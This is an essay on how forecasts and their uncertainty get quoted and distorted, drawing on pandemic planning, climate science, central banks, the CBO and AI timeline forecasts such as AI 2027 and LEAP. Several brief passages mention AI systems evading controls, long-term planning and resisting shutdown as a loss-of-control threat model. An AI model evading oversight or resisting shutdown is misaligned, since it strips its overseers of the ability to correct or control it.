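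For this purpose the number had to be shared and high enough to be worth preparing for, but it didn't have to be a good forecast. Climate policy gets a similar benefit from a common temperature target. A single estimate can also make scientists more persuasive. Hulme observes in *Scientific Consensus-seeking* that the IPCC's authority is widely thought to depend on its scientists speaking with one voice.

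But Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007) argue in *The Limits of Consensus* that the IPCC's emphasis on consensus anchored policymakers on expected outcomes, while more extreme possibilities got too little attention. Van der Sluijs (2010) adds that a consensus approach gives dissent too little exposure, and blames this for politicizing climate science.

A planning figure can also make a country seem better prepared than it is. The British plan named 750,000 deaths, but when the 2009 pandemic began, most areas were unprepared for that many and few were confident about the middle range. Hine asked ministers to decide how many deaths the country should prepare for, rather than proposing a better worst case. That would have made the figure an open choice, like the 2 °C target.

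Relying on one scenario did more harm later. Heather Hallett, who chairs Britain's public inquiry into Covid-19, concluded in her first report in July 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Its plans concentrated on flu, and a higher figure for flu deaths would not have fixed this. Hallett recommended assessing a wider range of scenarios instead of depending on reasonable worst cases.

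The evidence that an unfulfilled figure destroys trust is weaker. Hine describes the public's response in 2009 as calm and collaborative, but that doesn't show whether people believed the next warning less. Climate negotiations offer a clearer case of figures losing authority. In 2007 the IPCC published a table of the emission cuts that rich countries as a group would need to make to meet the 2 °C target. Negotiators initially found it useful. When the scientists behind it later published figures for developing countries as well, people challenged the numbers as unfair, and negotiators could no longer treat them as common ground. The numbers lost authority because of the value judgments in them, not because a forecast had failed.

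Governments can get the benefits of a fixed figure without the drawbacks. Planners can use one high figure to decide how many beds to prepare, while the government gives the public its current forecast with a range. Hine recommended publishing scientific forecasts at regular intervals, partly because frequent updates would make any one set of numbers less newsworthy. Readers would also see the forecasts change and better understand how uncertain they were. Describing those ranges in words can still cause confusion, since readers in tests often misunderstood the IPCC's probability terms.

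### What carries over to AI

A government could reasonably require its AI inspectors to be ready by 2030, just as British regions prepared for 65,000 deaths, without believing that AGI will arrive that year. But if a minister defended the date by saying that experts expect AGI in 2030, a later forecast would seem to remove the reason for the inspectors.

The Imperial study is a reason to be careful with AI forecasts that assume nobody intervenes. The AI Futures Project's dates for AGI now assume that nobody deliberately slows development. If governments or companies do slow it and AGI arrives late, people will probably call the dates wrong, even though the assumption behind them no longer held. The MIT panel's estimates for 18 types of AI risk are even more like the Imperial study's figure of 510,000 deaths, because they assume that nobody acts to reduce the risks. Anyone who quotes them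 should also give the panel's lower estimates, which assume safety measures.

Climate sensitivity is a less reliable guide to AI forecasts, because it is a physical property that scientists can estimate from independent evidence, such as ice-age temperatures and twentieth-century warming. AI forecasters have no comparable way to establish a 10 percent risk of extinction, and the arrival of AGI depends on investment, laws and what people decide to call AGI. If experts' ranges for AI narrow over the next decade, the change will be convincing only if it comes from separate kinds of evidence, as it did for climate, and not from a shared model or definition.

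Forecasting mistakes can also be corrected much faster in an epidemic. Hine says ministers facing an uncertain threat can either assume the worst and spend accordingly, or plan for the most likely outcome, watch events closely and adjust if necessary. The second approach was reasonably workable in principle for swine flu because deaths and hospital admissions gave new evidence every week. Forecasters of AI abilities get new evidence every few months, when companies release new models. Evidence about extinction risk is only indirect, such as whether AI systems evade controls, and nobody knows how much each incident should change an estimate.

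Even evidence collected weekly can arrive late. Ferguson and colleagues expected a delay of two to three weeks before restrictions affected the number of people in hospital. An epidemic that doubles every five days doubles about three or four times during that delay, growing 7-fold to 18-fold. In early 2026 Kokotajlo expected the length of tasks AI can complete to double every four months. At that rate, it would double nine times in the three years a legislature might take to pass a law. Task length doesn't measure danger, and the trend may not last, but a government that plans to watch AI and change course would need powers it can use in much less than three years.

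## Choosing words, ranges and charts that survive quotation

Experiments suggest that publishing a forecast with a numerical range reduces public trust very little, and that vague words reduce it more. Officials who want to publish a range often worry that admitting uncertainty will make the public trust them less. But most of these experiments measure only the first reader's reaction, and that reader can leave out the range when passing the forecast on.

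### What a range costs in trust

van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, ran five experiments with 5,780 people. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. One group saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Another also saw a range, in this case 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. The remaining group saw the estimate with a statement that it was uncertain and "could be somewhat higher or lower".

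The table pools the four online experiments and shows, in standard deviations, how far each format moved readers' average ratings compared with giving the estimate alone.

| Added to the estimate | How uncertain the number seems | Trust in the number | Trust in its source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A numerical range | +0.43 | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| A statement in words | +0.88 | −0.55 | −0.21 |

If ratings follow a bell curve, about 56 percent of people who saw the estimate alone trusted the number more than the average person who saw a range did, and about 71 percent trusted it more than the average person who saw the statement in words. The effect of a range on trust in the source was too small to distinguish from zero.

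The fifth experiment took place on the BBC News website in October 2019. Each reader of a live article saw one of three versions: unemployment had risen to 3.9%, to "an estimated 3.9%", or to an estimated 3.9% "(between 3.7% and 4.1%)". Among the 1,531 people who answered the survey, those shown the range found the figure more uncertain but trusted it and the statisticians just as much. The respondents already thought well of the statisticians, so a more suspicious audience might react differently. But in the experiment on migration figures, people with negative views of immigration responded to the uncertainty the same way as everyone else.

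Words such as "estimated" and "around" did not reduce trust, but they did not make the number seem more uncertain either. In one experiment, a range significantly reduced trust when it replaced the central estimate but not when it appeared beside it, so printing both is safer.

Halving or doubling the width of the range had no clear effect on how uncertain people thought the number was, probably because they had nothing to compare it with. Readers may therefore see "2027 to 2048" as about as uncertain as "2027 to 2031", unless the text explains how much less the forecaster who gives the wider range knows.

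A later survey experiment with 10,519 people had similar results. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) found that giving a range around Covid-19 statistics may slightly reduce trust in the number but has no effect on trust in the source.

All these studies used official statistics about the present, mostly with fairly narrow ranges. Older research on environmental health risks may be a better guide to AI risk, and its results are more mixed. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes one study in which most people took a range as a sign that the government was honest. In a follow-up, people were evenly split on this, and about a third thought the range made the government look less competent. Across several such studies, 25 to 49 percent of people saw ranges as a sign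 of honesty and competence, and 8 to 20 percent saw the opposite.

### Words that readers hear differently

Besides "likely", the IPCC gives fixed meanings to other probability terms, such as "unlikely" (less than 33 percent) and "very unlikely" (less than 10 percent). David Budescu and colleagues asked more than 10,000 people in 24 countries what they understood by such terms. According to Verma, Howgego and Padma, some people were randomly given the words alone and others were given them with numbers, as in "very likely (more than 90 per cent)".

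Only 27 percent of people interpreted the IPCC's probability terms as intended, according to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*. Adding numbers to the terms raised this to 40 percent, but most people still misinterpreted them. People tended to place the terms too close to 50 percent, so likely events seemed less likely than the IPCC meant and unlikely events seemed more likely.

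People also disagree about what a probability word means. Juanchich (2020), in *Negations in Uncertainty Lexicon*, notes that some take "unlikely" to mean a 5 percent chance and others a 50 percent chance. Even someone who knows the IPCC's definition can't tell whether an "unlikely" catastrophe has a 1 percent or a 30 percent chance. Budescu (2016) advised the IPCC to let its authors print a narrower range beside the word when the evidence supports one, for example "Likely (65%-75%)".

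The choice of word can also suggest a conclusion. "Extinction is unlikely" and "there is a small chance of extinction" could both describe a 5 percent risk, but the first sounds reassuring and the second sounds like a warning. The IPCC recommends negative terms such as "unlikely" for low probabilities. Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues (2025) disagree with this practice in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*.

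Writers who expect to be quoted should put the number before the words that describe it. A journalist who shortens "very unlikely (5 percent)" may keep only the words, but one who cuts off the end of "a 5 percent chance, which is very unlikely" will keep the number.

### Fan charts, dots and cones

A fan chart shows a forecast as shaded bands that widen over time, with a stated probability that the outcome will fall inside them. The Bank of England introduced its fan charts in 1992, and Manski praised them in 2018 as a good example of how to show uncertainty. In 2024 Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, recommended that the Bank drop them.

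Bernanke (2024), in *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, found that the media rarely showed the Bank's fan charts. Most of the journalists and market participants he interviewed thought the charts did little to communicate uncertainty. The bands also looked more precise than they were. The Bank based them on its past forecasting errors, but its rate-setters then widened or tilted them by judgment, with little or no analysis to support the changes. Bernanke wanted the Bank to publish alternative scenarios and its record of forecasting errors, and to describe the risks in words.

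His evidence about the media is a strong argument against relying on a chart, because newspapers that don't print the chart can still quote the central figure on its own. His preference for describing risks in words is harder to reconcile with the experiments, in which readers misjudged probability terms and vague statements reduced trust. He has a reason for it, since a number that nobody can justify is also misleading. But the error record would give readers numbers with a firm basis, so it deserves more prominence than the words.

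The Federal Reserve publishes a "dot plot", in which each dot is one official's projection of interest rates. Bernanke explains that officials give the rate they consider appropriate, which may differ from the rate they expect the committee to set. People can easily mistake the median dot for a committee decision. The spread of the dots shows how much officials disagree, but not how unsure each of them is. A chart of experts' median dates for AGI would also leave out each expert's uncertainty.

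American weather forecasters draw a cone to show the probable path of a hurricane's centre. They have traditionally based its width on past forecast errors, so that the centre stays inside about two-thirds of the time. Some people think the widening cone means that the storm will grow, and others think they are safe if they live outside it, although wind and flooding can reach far beyond the centre's path. Many also pay too much attention to the line down the middle. In August 2004 the line for Hurricane Charley ran to Tampa Bay, but the storm came ashore well to the south, near Punta Gorda, where many residents were surprised even though the town was inside the cone.

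Charts can put some readers at a disadvantage. The 2019 review describes small focus groups in which women saw a graph of how much mammograms reduce deaths from breast cancer. The graph's confidence interval confused women in the less-educated groups and made them trust the information less, while women in the more-educated groups generally wanted the interval shown.

### Scenarios and their lost conditions

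The Bank of England said it would accept all twelve of Bernanke's recommendations, according to MNI's *Bernanke Review Tells BOE to Shift to Scenario Analysis*. In April 2026, when war in the Middle East had made energy prices very hard to predict, the Bank published three scenarios and no central forecast. It had done this only once before in recent memory, in May 2020. Reuters (2026) summarized all three scenarios, including the mildest, in which inflation peaked at a little over 3.5 percent at the end of the year. Alan Taylor, one of the Bank's rate-setters, says in *Central reservations* that the reaction was mostly positive.

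Other people can still reduce whatever the Bank publishes to one number. On a day when the Bank raised interest rates and forecast higher inflation, the Resolution Foundation's headline was *Bank pushes up inflation peak to 4.9 per cent*.

A conditional forecast can also be quoted without its condition. In August 2022 the Bank forecast high inflation and a long recession, assuming that the government would not help households with their energy bills, although people generally expected it to. Bernanke thinks the rate-setters would almost certainly have considered some other forecast more reasonable. Readers who missed the assumption would have thought that the Bank expected the recession. Bernanke advises the Bank to attach explanations strong enough to "penetrate media coverage" whenever it has to publish a forecast it doesn't fully believe.

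### The case for giving one number anyway

Manski calls exact predictions that rest on weak assumptions "incredible certitude." He quotes the economist Alan Auerbach, who wrote that some estimates of how a tax change will affect revenue are so uncertain that an honest analyst could report half or twice the published number.

Manski proposes that the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) publish a low and a high figure for each bill. These could be set so that the outcome has a 10 percent chance of falling below the low figure and a 10 percent chance of exceeding the high one. If the accounts need a single number, Manski (2014) would have the CBO choose one between the two by a fixed convention. He fears that without a published range, people will stop accepting the CBO's estimates once they realize how fragile they are.

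According to a story economists tell, President Lyndon Johnson answered a forecast given as a range with "Ranges are for cattle. Give me a number." Elmendorf (2014), then the CBO's director, made a more careful case for single numbers in *Communicating Uncertainty in Budgetary and Economic Estimates*. He pointed out that budget resolutions, pay-as-you-go law and parliamentary rules all require a specific amount. Most of the office's models don't readily produce ranges, and working one out can take considerable time. Ranges also sometimes confuse the debate because "people tend to cite the part of a range they prefer".

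The office still gives a single amount for each bill, including in CBO (2025), its guide to the uncertainty in its estimates. Manski reviewed the guide in draft. One of its examples is a 2019 bill ordering a study of the condition of every public school. The office assumed that the Department of Education would inspect a sample of schools, and the estimate would have been higher if it had assumed extensive visits.

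Elmendorf's legal argument shows that Congress needs one number, but not that the number must appear without a range. Manski's convention meets that requirement, which doesn't apply to AI dates anyway. Lacking a sound basis for a range is a bigger problem for AI forecasters, who have even less evidence than the CBO. But many of them have already worked out a full distribution, so publishing a range takes no extra work. The remaining objection is that people will quote whichever end of the range suits them.

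### What Congress did with a range

The CBO does publish ranges in some reports that aren't formal cost estimates. Its July 2019 report, *The Effects on Employment and Family Income of Increasing the Federal Minimum Wage*, examined a plan to raise the minimum to $15 an hour by 2025. The median estimate was 1.3 million jobs lost, with about a two-thirds chance that the loss would be between roughly zero and 3.7 million.

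Elmendorf's prediction came true within hours. ThinkProgress, a left-leaning site, collected tweets from Republican members of Congress who opposed the plan. Steve Scalise, Paul Mitchell and Kevin Brady all put the loss at up to 3.7 million jobs. Doug LaMalfa wrote that the plan would eliminate "1.3-3.7 million jobs", which turned the median into the lowest possible loss. Senator Rand Paul later said that almost 4 million people "will lose their jobs".

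Supporters of the plan also picked the figures that helped them. *Chairman Scott Statement on CBO Report on Minimum Wage* (Scott, 2019) opened with the benefits, including a raise for "up to 27 million workers". Supporters could have said, as truthfully as Scalise, that the plan might eliminate no jobs.

News reports differed in whether they kept the range. TheBlaze's *New report shows how many jobs could be lost* opened with the 1.3 million figure and no range. *$15 Minimum Wage Would Bring Mixed Fortunes for U.S. Workers*, an article reposted by the House Education and Workforce Committee Democrats, gave the median and both ends of the range and explained why the range was so wide. A range can therefore survive quotation if a reporter has the space and the will to include it.

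The high figure stayed in use even after the CBO published a new analysis in February 2021 with an average estimate of 1.4 million jobs lost. Nichols (2021), in *GOP House Leader Kevin McCarthy Distorts Job Loss Estimates*, found that McCarthy cited the new analysis but gave the loss as up to 3.7 million, the top of the 2019 range.

These quotations show how ranges get cut down, but not how often, because they come from one partisan fight and ThinkProgress chose them to embarrass one side. "Up to 3.7 million" sounds like a limit, although the office saw a one in three chance that the result would fall outside its range. If that chance splits evenly between the two ends, there was about a one in six chance of a larger loss. Quoting the full range without the median would also have misled readers. The range's midpoint is 1.85 million, well above the median of 1.3 million, because the possible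 losses extend further above the median than below it. Forecast ranges for AI dates are usually more lopsided, so they need a median beside them.

### One forecast written four ways

The table below shows the invented milestone forecast from the start of 2026 in four forms. In the version with scenarios, the forecaster also sees an even chance that AI will greatly speed up AI research.

| Form | What the forecaster writes | What a one-line quotation would probably keep |
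|---|---|---|
| Median alone | "Our median date for the milestone is 2029." | "AI milestone expected in 2029" |
| Range | "We are 80 percent sure that the milestone will arrive between early 2027 and 2048, with a median of 2029." | "AI milestone could arrive as early as 2027", or "may not arrive until 2048" |
| Chances by three dates | "The milestone has a 28 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2027, 62 percent by the end of 2030 and 80 percent by the end of 2035." | "62 percent chance of AI milestone by 2030" |
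| Two scenarios | "There is an even chance that AI greatly speeds up AI research. If it does, the milestone has a 90 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2030. If it doesn't, the chance is 34 percent." | "90 percent chance of AI milestone by 2030" |

The median is the easiest to remember and the best choice if a form has room for only one date. Quoting it alone leaves out a 46 percent chance that the milestone arrives after 2029 or never.

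The range gives a planner much more information, but either end is easy to quote without its probability. "As early as 2027" is true, and so was "up to 3.7 million". But a reader wouldn't learn from either quotation that the forecaster sees only about a 10 percent chance of arrival before the range starts and another 10 percent chance of arrival after it ends.

Forecasts that give the probability of an event by each of three dates survive quotation best. People can still choose the date they like, and an advocate of urgent action will prefer 2030 while a skeptic prefers 2027. But any date they quote comes with a probability, and the quotation is true by itself. Three pairs of numbers are harder to take in than one year, though, and a careless writer can still turn 62 percent into "experts expect".

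The scenarios are the most useful for planning, because officials can use them to decide what to watch for, but they are also the most misleading when quoted badly. The overall chance by the end of 2030 is 62 percent (0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 34), so a headline that quotes the 90 percent without its "if" overstates the chance by 28 percentage points. A skeptic could understate it by the same amount by quoting only the 34 percent.

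A forecaster can present a forecast in more than one form, as long as the sentence most likely to be quoted comes first. For this forecast, that sentence could be "The milestone has a 28 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and a 62 percent chance by the end of 2030". The median, the range and the scenarios can follow. If the forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development, the first sentence should begin with that condition, because people who shorten a sentence usually cut the end.

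## What AI forecasters have tried, and how it was reported

AI forecasters have tried many of the obvious remedies, including ranges, probabilities of an outcome by several dates, and explanatory notes. The evidence on how well these work comes from individual cases, which people mostly wrote about because something had gone wrong. It is therefore more useful for understanding how a remedy can fail than for estimating how often it does.

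### Notes, tables and adjustable models

On 22 November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note about uncertainty to the foreword of *AI 2027*, but newspapers still misreported the group's forecasts in January 2026. The note may have been too vague to help. It described the medians only as "somewhat longer" and linked those words to a general explanation of lopsided histograms.

After the newspaper stories, AI Futures Project conceded that it hadn't reported its old medians or its new most likely years very prominently. It published a table giving the most likely year, the median, and the date the model produces when every input is at its median. The table also separates the authors' own forecasts from the model's output, so a reporter who finds it can compare figures of the same kind. But in October Voss was still reporting the seven-year delay. One article is little evidence about the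 press in general, but it shows that a correction on a forecaster's blog doesn't reach everyone who repeats the error.

The group's model is on a website where visitors can change the inputs and see how the dates change. This helps them learn how much a date depends on assumptions, but the site still has to show a default date. Reporters mistook that date for Kokotajlo's when it came from Lifland's settings, so the group later made Kokotajlo's settings the default.

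The change makes that mistake less likely, but most visitors may still leave with only one date. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was about four years earlier than Lifland's at the time, so the switch presumably moved the displayed dates earlier even though neither man had changed his mind. Opening the page with both men's dates would have avoided this and made their disagreement easy to see.

Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus show the whole distribution of their users' forecasts. Around the time *AI 2027* came out, the Metaculus chart for AGI showed a most likely date near the end of 2027 and a median in 2031. People who cite the platform can still reduce a chart like this to one date. In the comments on titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a critic of the survey cites Metaculus's median forecast of mid-2032 for a reliable household robot and mentions the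 question's detailed criteria, but not the spread of the forecast.

### Several questions and several groups

AI Impacts asks several versions of its main questions and reports the results for each. This let it report that in 2023 the median estimate of the risk of extinction or a similarly bad outcome was at least 5 percent for every version.

Asking several versions of a question has also misled some readers about the response rate. AI Impacts explains in its FAQ that the survey randomly gave each respondent one of three similar questions, and 95 percent of respondents answered one of them. Only about a quarter answered the version about extinction within 100 years, which led some readers to think that the rest had skipped it. People who cite the survey also tend to choose one version, and most of the papers that Adamczewski checked did this when citing its dates.

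The Forecasting Research Institute reports separate results for each group on its expert panel, LEAP, including median answers from spring 2026. The panel has more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. If the institute pooled all their answers, about 80 percent would come from the public.

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance by 2050 of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | 62% | 70% | 35% |
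| Year when AI can do eight-hour software tasks with 80 percent success | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |

A pooled figure would hide the nine-year gap between superforecasters and the public. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters were much less worried about AI than the experts were, but on both questions in the table they expect more from AI than the experts do, or expect it sooner.

The institute also repeats questions with the same people, which is the cleanest way to show whether opinion has changed. In 2025 and again nine months later, panelists rated how much AI will matter by 2040 on a scale where 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These increases can't be due to a change in who responded.

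But a summary can lose detail even when the forecasters write it themselves. The institute states in one heading that rapid AI progress makes a global AI catastrophe roughly five times as likely as slow progress does. That matches the experts' figures for 2050 and 2100, but they put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at 0.08 percent with slow progress and 1 percent with rapid progress, more than a twelvefold increase.

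The Forecasting Research Institute gives two definitions of AGI for the same forecast, and a journalist could accurately quote either. In the main text, AGI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 percent of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. In a footnote, it must beat "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, with no limit on cost.

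Whether a forecast has come true can also depend on how its terms are defined. The median expert gave a 50 percent chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The Forecasting Research Institute didn't count this because both models had already been released. Anyone who had read only that experts saw an even chance of "government restrictions on AI by 2030" would think the forecast had already come true.

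### A correction that missed the same page

The institute's best-known correction concerned the 23 percent figure for rapid AI progress. In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), titotal quotes the survey question and shows that the original report described the figure in two ways, neither of which matched the question's wording.

| Where | What the 23 percent is |
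|---|---|
| Survey question | The share of panelists who will choose "rapid" |
| Footnote in the original report | The probability that panelists will choose "rapid" |
| Main text of the original report | The chance that "rapid" is the best match for the world in 2030 |
| Corrected report and launch post | The share of panelists who will choose "rapid" |
| Automatic summary below the corrected launch post | The chance of very rapid, "AGI-like" progress |

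The institute corrected the launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, as well as the report. But the forum that hosts the post had generated a summary, which still gives "only a 23% chance". The summary also adds the label "AGI-like", which makes the claim easier to quote but less accurate. It does keep the range of expert opinion on another question, whether AI will substantially help solve a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040. The most optimistic quarter of experts put the chance at 81 percent or more, and the least optimistic quarter put it at 30 percent.

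The launch post contains a second 23 percent figure, the share of experts who predicted that AI would master FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, by the end of 2030. Someone working from notes could easily confuse the two.

### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is the closest thing AI has to an IPCC assessment. Independent experts led by Yoshua Bengio wrote it, with advice from a panel nominated by more than 30 countries and several international organizations. Neither its summary nor its key findings on loss of control gives an overall probability of catastrophe. According to the report, expert opinion on the likelihood of losing control of AI "varies greatly", with some experts considering it implausible and others considering it likely enough to deserve attention given how severe it would be.

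They use four scenarios from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) for progress up to 2030, and call all four plausible without giving odds.

| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Does tasks that take people hours, but unreliably | Passenger aircraft speed, which levelled off around 1960 |
| Progress slows | A useful assistant | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s |
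| Progress continues | Does many month-long professional tasks on a computer | Moore's law |
| Progress accelerates | Matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks | DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

The comparisons help because each is a real case of a trend stopping, slowing, continuing or speeding up. But a minister who learns only that all four outcomes are plausible can't tell whether a speed-up has a 2 percent or a 40 percent chance, and those would justify very different budgets.

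The paper does include some numbers. In a pilot study, AI forecasting experts gave a median 20 percent chance that the next few years would compress six years of AI progress into two, while superforecasters gave 8 percent. Keeping the two groups separate is a small success for that way of presenting forecasts. The next sentence in the paper is less careful, reporting only that "forecasters' estimates" increased to 18 percent if AI outperforms people on month-long research projects. That must mean the superforecasters, since the experts were already at 20 percent.

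One of the report's trend projections has already proved too slow. The report said that AI could complete software tasks of about half an hour with 80 percent success, and that it would manage tasks of several hours by 2027 if the trend continued. METR measured 3.1 hours in May 2026, three months after publication. The report's scenarios have held up better, partly because they cover almost every possible outcome.

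There were reasons to leave out an overall probability. Experts disagree enormously about it, and a figure in a document backed by so many governments would have made the question look far more settled than it is. But the document could have included the range of published estimates beside the word "greatly" to show how far apart the experts are.

### What other people kept

The four newspaper and magazine headlines that AI Futures Project listed in January 2026, and the one from October, included little of its revised forecast.

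| Publication | Event in the headline | Timing in the headline |
|---|---|---|
| *The Guardian* | "Possible destruction of humanity" | Delayed, with no year |
| *The Independent* | "Last technology humanity ever builds" | A "doom timeline", with no year |
| *Inc* | The end of humanity | Originally 2027, now changing |
| *Daily Mirror* | "Terrifying end of humanity" | "Exactly how long is left" |
| Voss | AGI | 2034 |

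None of the five headlines gives a range. The original forecast was about AI reaching certain levels of ability, but four of the headlines made it about the fate of humanity. Only *The Guardian* ("possible") and *The Independent* ("could") expressed any doubt. The *Daily Mirror* promised an exact date, though the forecasters had called the date highly uncertain. Voss was the most careful about when the forecast was made and stated in the article that the revision was from January 2026, but readers would still not know that the group had published two updates since.

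The group didn't settle until August on the condition that nobody deliberately slows AI down, so no earlier headline could have included it. The forecasters chose the four January examples because they objected to the articles, so the list can't show how often reporters get such forecasts right.

Four summaries by other organizations reported the International AI Safety Report more faithfully. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* keeps the point that progress could slow, plateau or accelerate. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* notes that experts disagree widely about loss of control, and explains that AI would first have to become able to evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and resist being shut down. The law firm Trowers & Hamlins notes that the report draws on OECD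 scenarios and the Forecasting Research Institute's work.

The fourth summary, *International AI safety report 2026* (2025) from Australia's Department of Industry, keeps the range of paths to 2030 but makes it unclear how recent the evidence is. The page lists its publication date as 3 February 2025, a year before the edition it describes, and its last update as 1 June 2026. The report's evidence predates December 2025. An official who relied on the June date would think the findings were at least six months more recent than they were.

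These examples don't fairly test whether scenarios are reported more faithfully than dates, because lawyers and civil servants wrote at least two of the summaries for readers who wanted the details, while the *Daily Mirror* was competing for online readers. Scenarios may have an advantage, since they give no percentage to quote on its own. A fair test would compare how the same newspapers report both kinds of forecast.

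The latest round of forecasts got a more careful headline. In November 2026, after several forecasters had shortened their dates, Croxton's *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026) ran under a headline in which experts said superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year". That wording gives the early end of the range without a probability, much as members of Congress quoted "up to 3.7 million" lost jobs, but it is still more cautious than the title of the AI Futures Project's own November update.

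### What careful presentation costs

A scenario with a year in its title can reach people who would never read a table of probabilities. *AI 2027* had millions of readers. It argues that a concrete story also helps people notice questions they would otherwise miss, and compares this to the American military gaming out a war over Taiwan.

Concrete predictions are also easier to check early. A median forecast of 2030 for AGI can't be scored in 2026. Although the scenario's year misled people, its detailed predictions for 2025 could be checked, and Lifland and Kokotajlo compared them with what had happened. They calculated that at 65 percent of the scenario's pace, the move from full coding automation to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, before allowing for other changes in the speed of research.

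The scenario could have been just as detailed with a later date. According to Astral Codex Ten at the launch, the group kept 2027 partly because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year and partly because "it would be annoying to change". That reluctance is understandable in a long story with a month-by-month plot, but changing the date might have been less trouble than the corrections that followed.

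A little evidence suggests that definite titles attract more attention. The November 2026 update got 209 likes on the group's blog, compared with 118 for the August one, whose title included the words "Uplift and Revenue". But the November news was also much more dramatic, so the title may not have affected the number of likes.

Leaving out a number also has a drawback, because reporters who want one can find it elsewhere. A reporter who finds no figure in the International AI Safety Report could easily attach the 20 percent that its chair, Bengio, gave in 2023, and that figure would then seem to have the backing of 30 countries. Publishing a range of estimates with their sources would make that substitution less tempting.

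Careful presentation also doesn't make a forecast accurate. Superforecasters usually forecast in probabilities, yet they did worse than company leaders when Todd scored recent predictions. Todd was accused of believing company hype for arguing in a March 2025 article that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, but the article's figures for AI capabilities by the end of 2026 turned out to be too low. Officials should prefer forecasts with ranges because ranges show how much could go wrong, but they shouldn't assume that the best-presented forecast is the most accurate.

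Regular updates are meant to make revisions seem normal. When AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts in April 2026, it reminded readers that it had promised to update "in both directions", and it tentatively planned to publish every quarter. Other work delayed the next update until mid-August. Lifland and colleagues rushed out the November update because they thought METR's findings were urgent, and warned that it might contain modelling errors. They also used it to call for a pause or a substantial slowdown in AI development, which gives skeptics a reason to see the forecast as campaigning.

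Updates published in response to surprising events will usually report a large change, so each is likely to make news. A fixed timetable would also produce updates that report little change, which are useful but unlikely to make news. For example, when the Forecasting Research Institute repeated its question about AI's importance after nine months, 74 percent of participants had moved by no more than one point on the scale.
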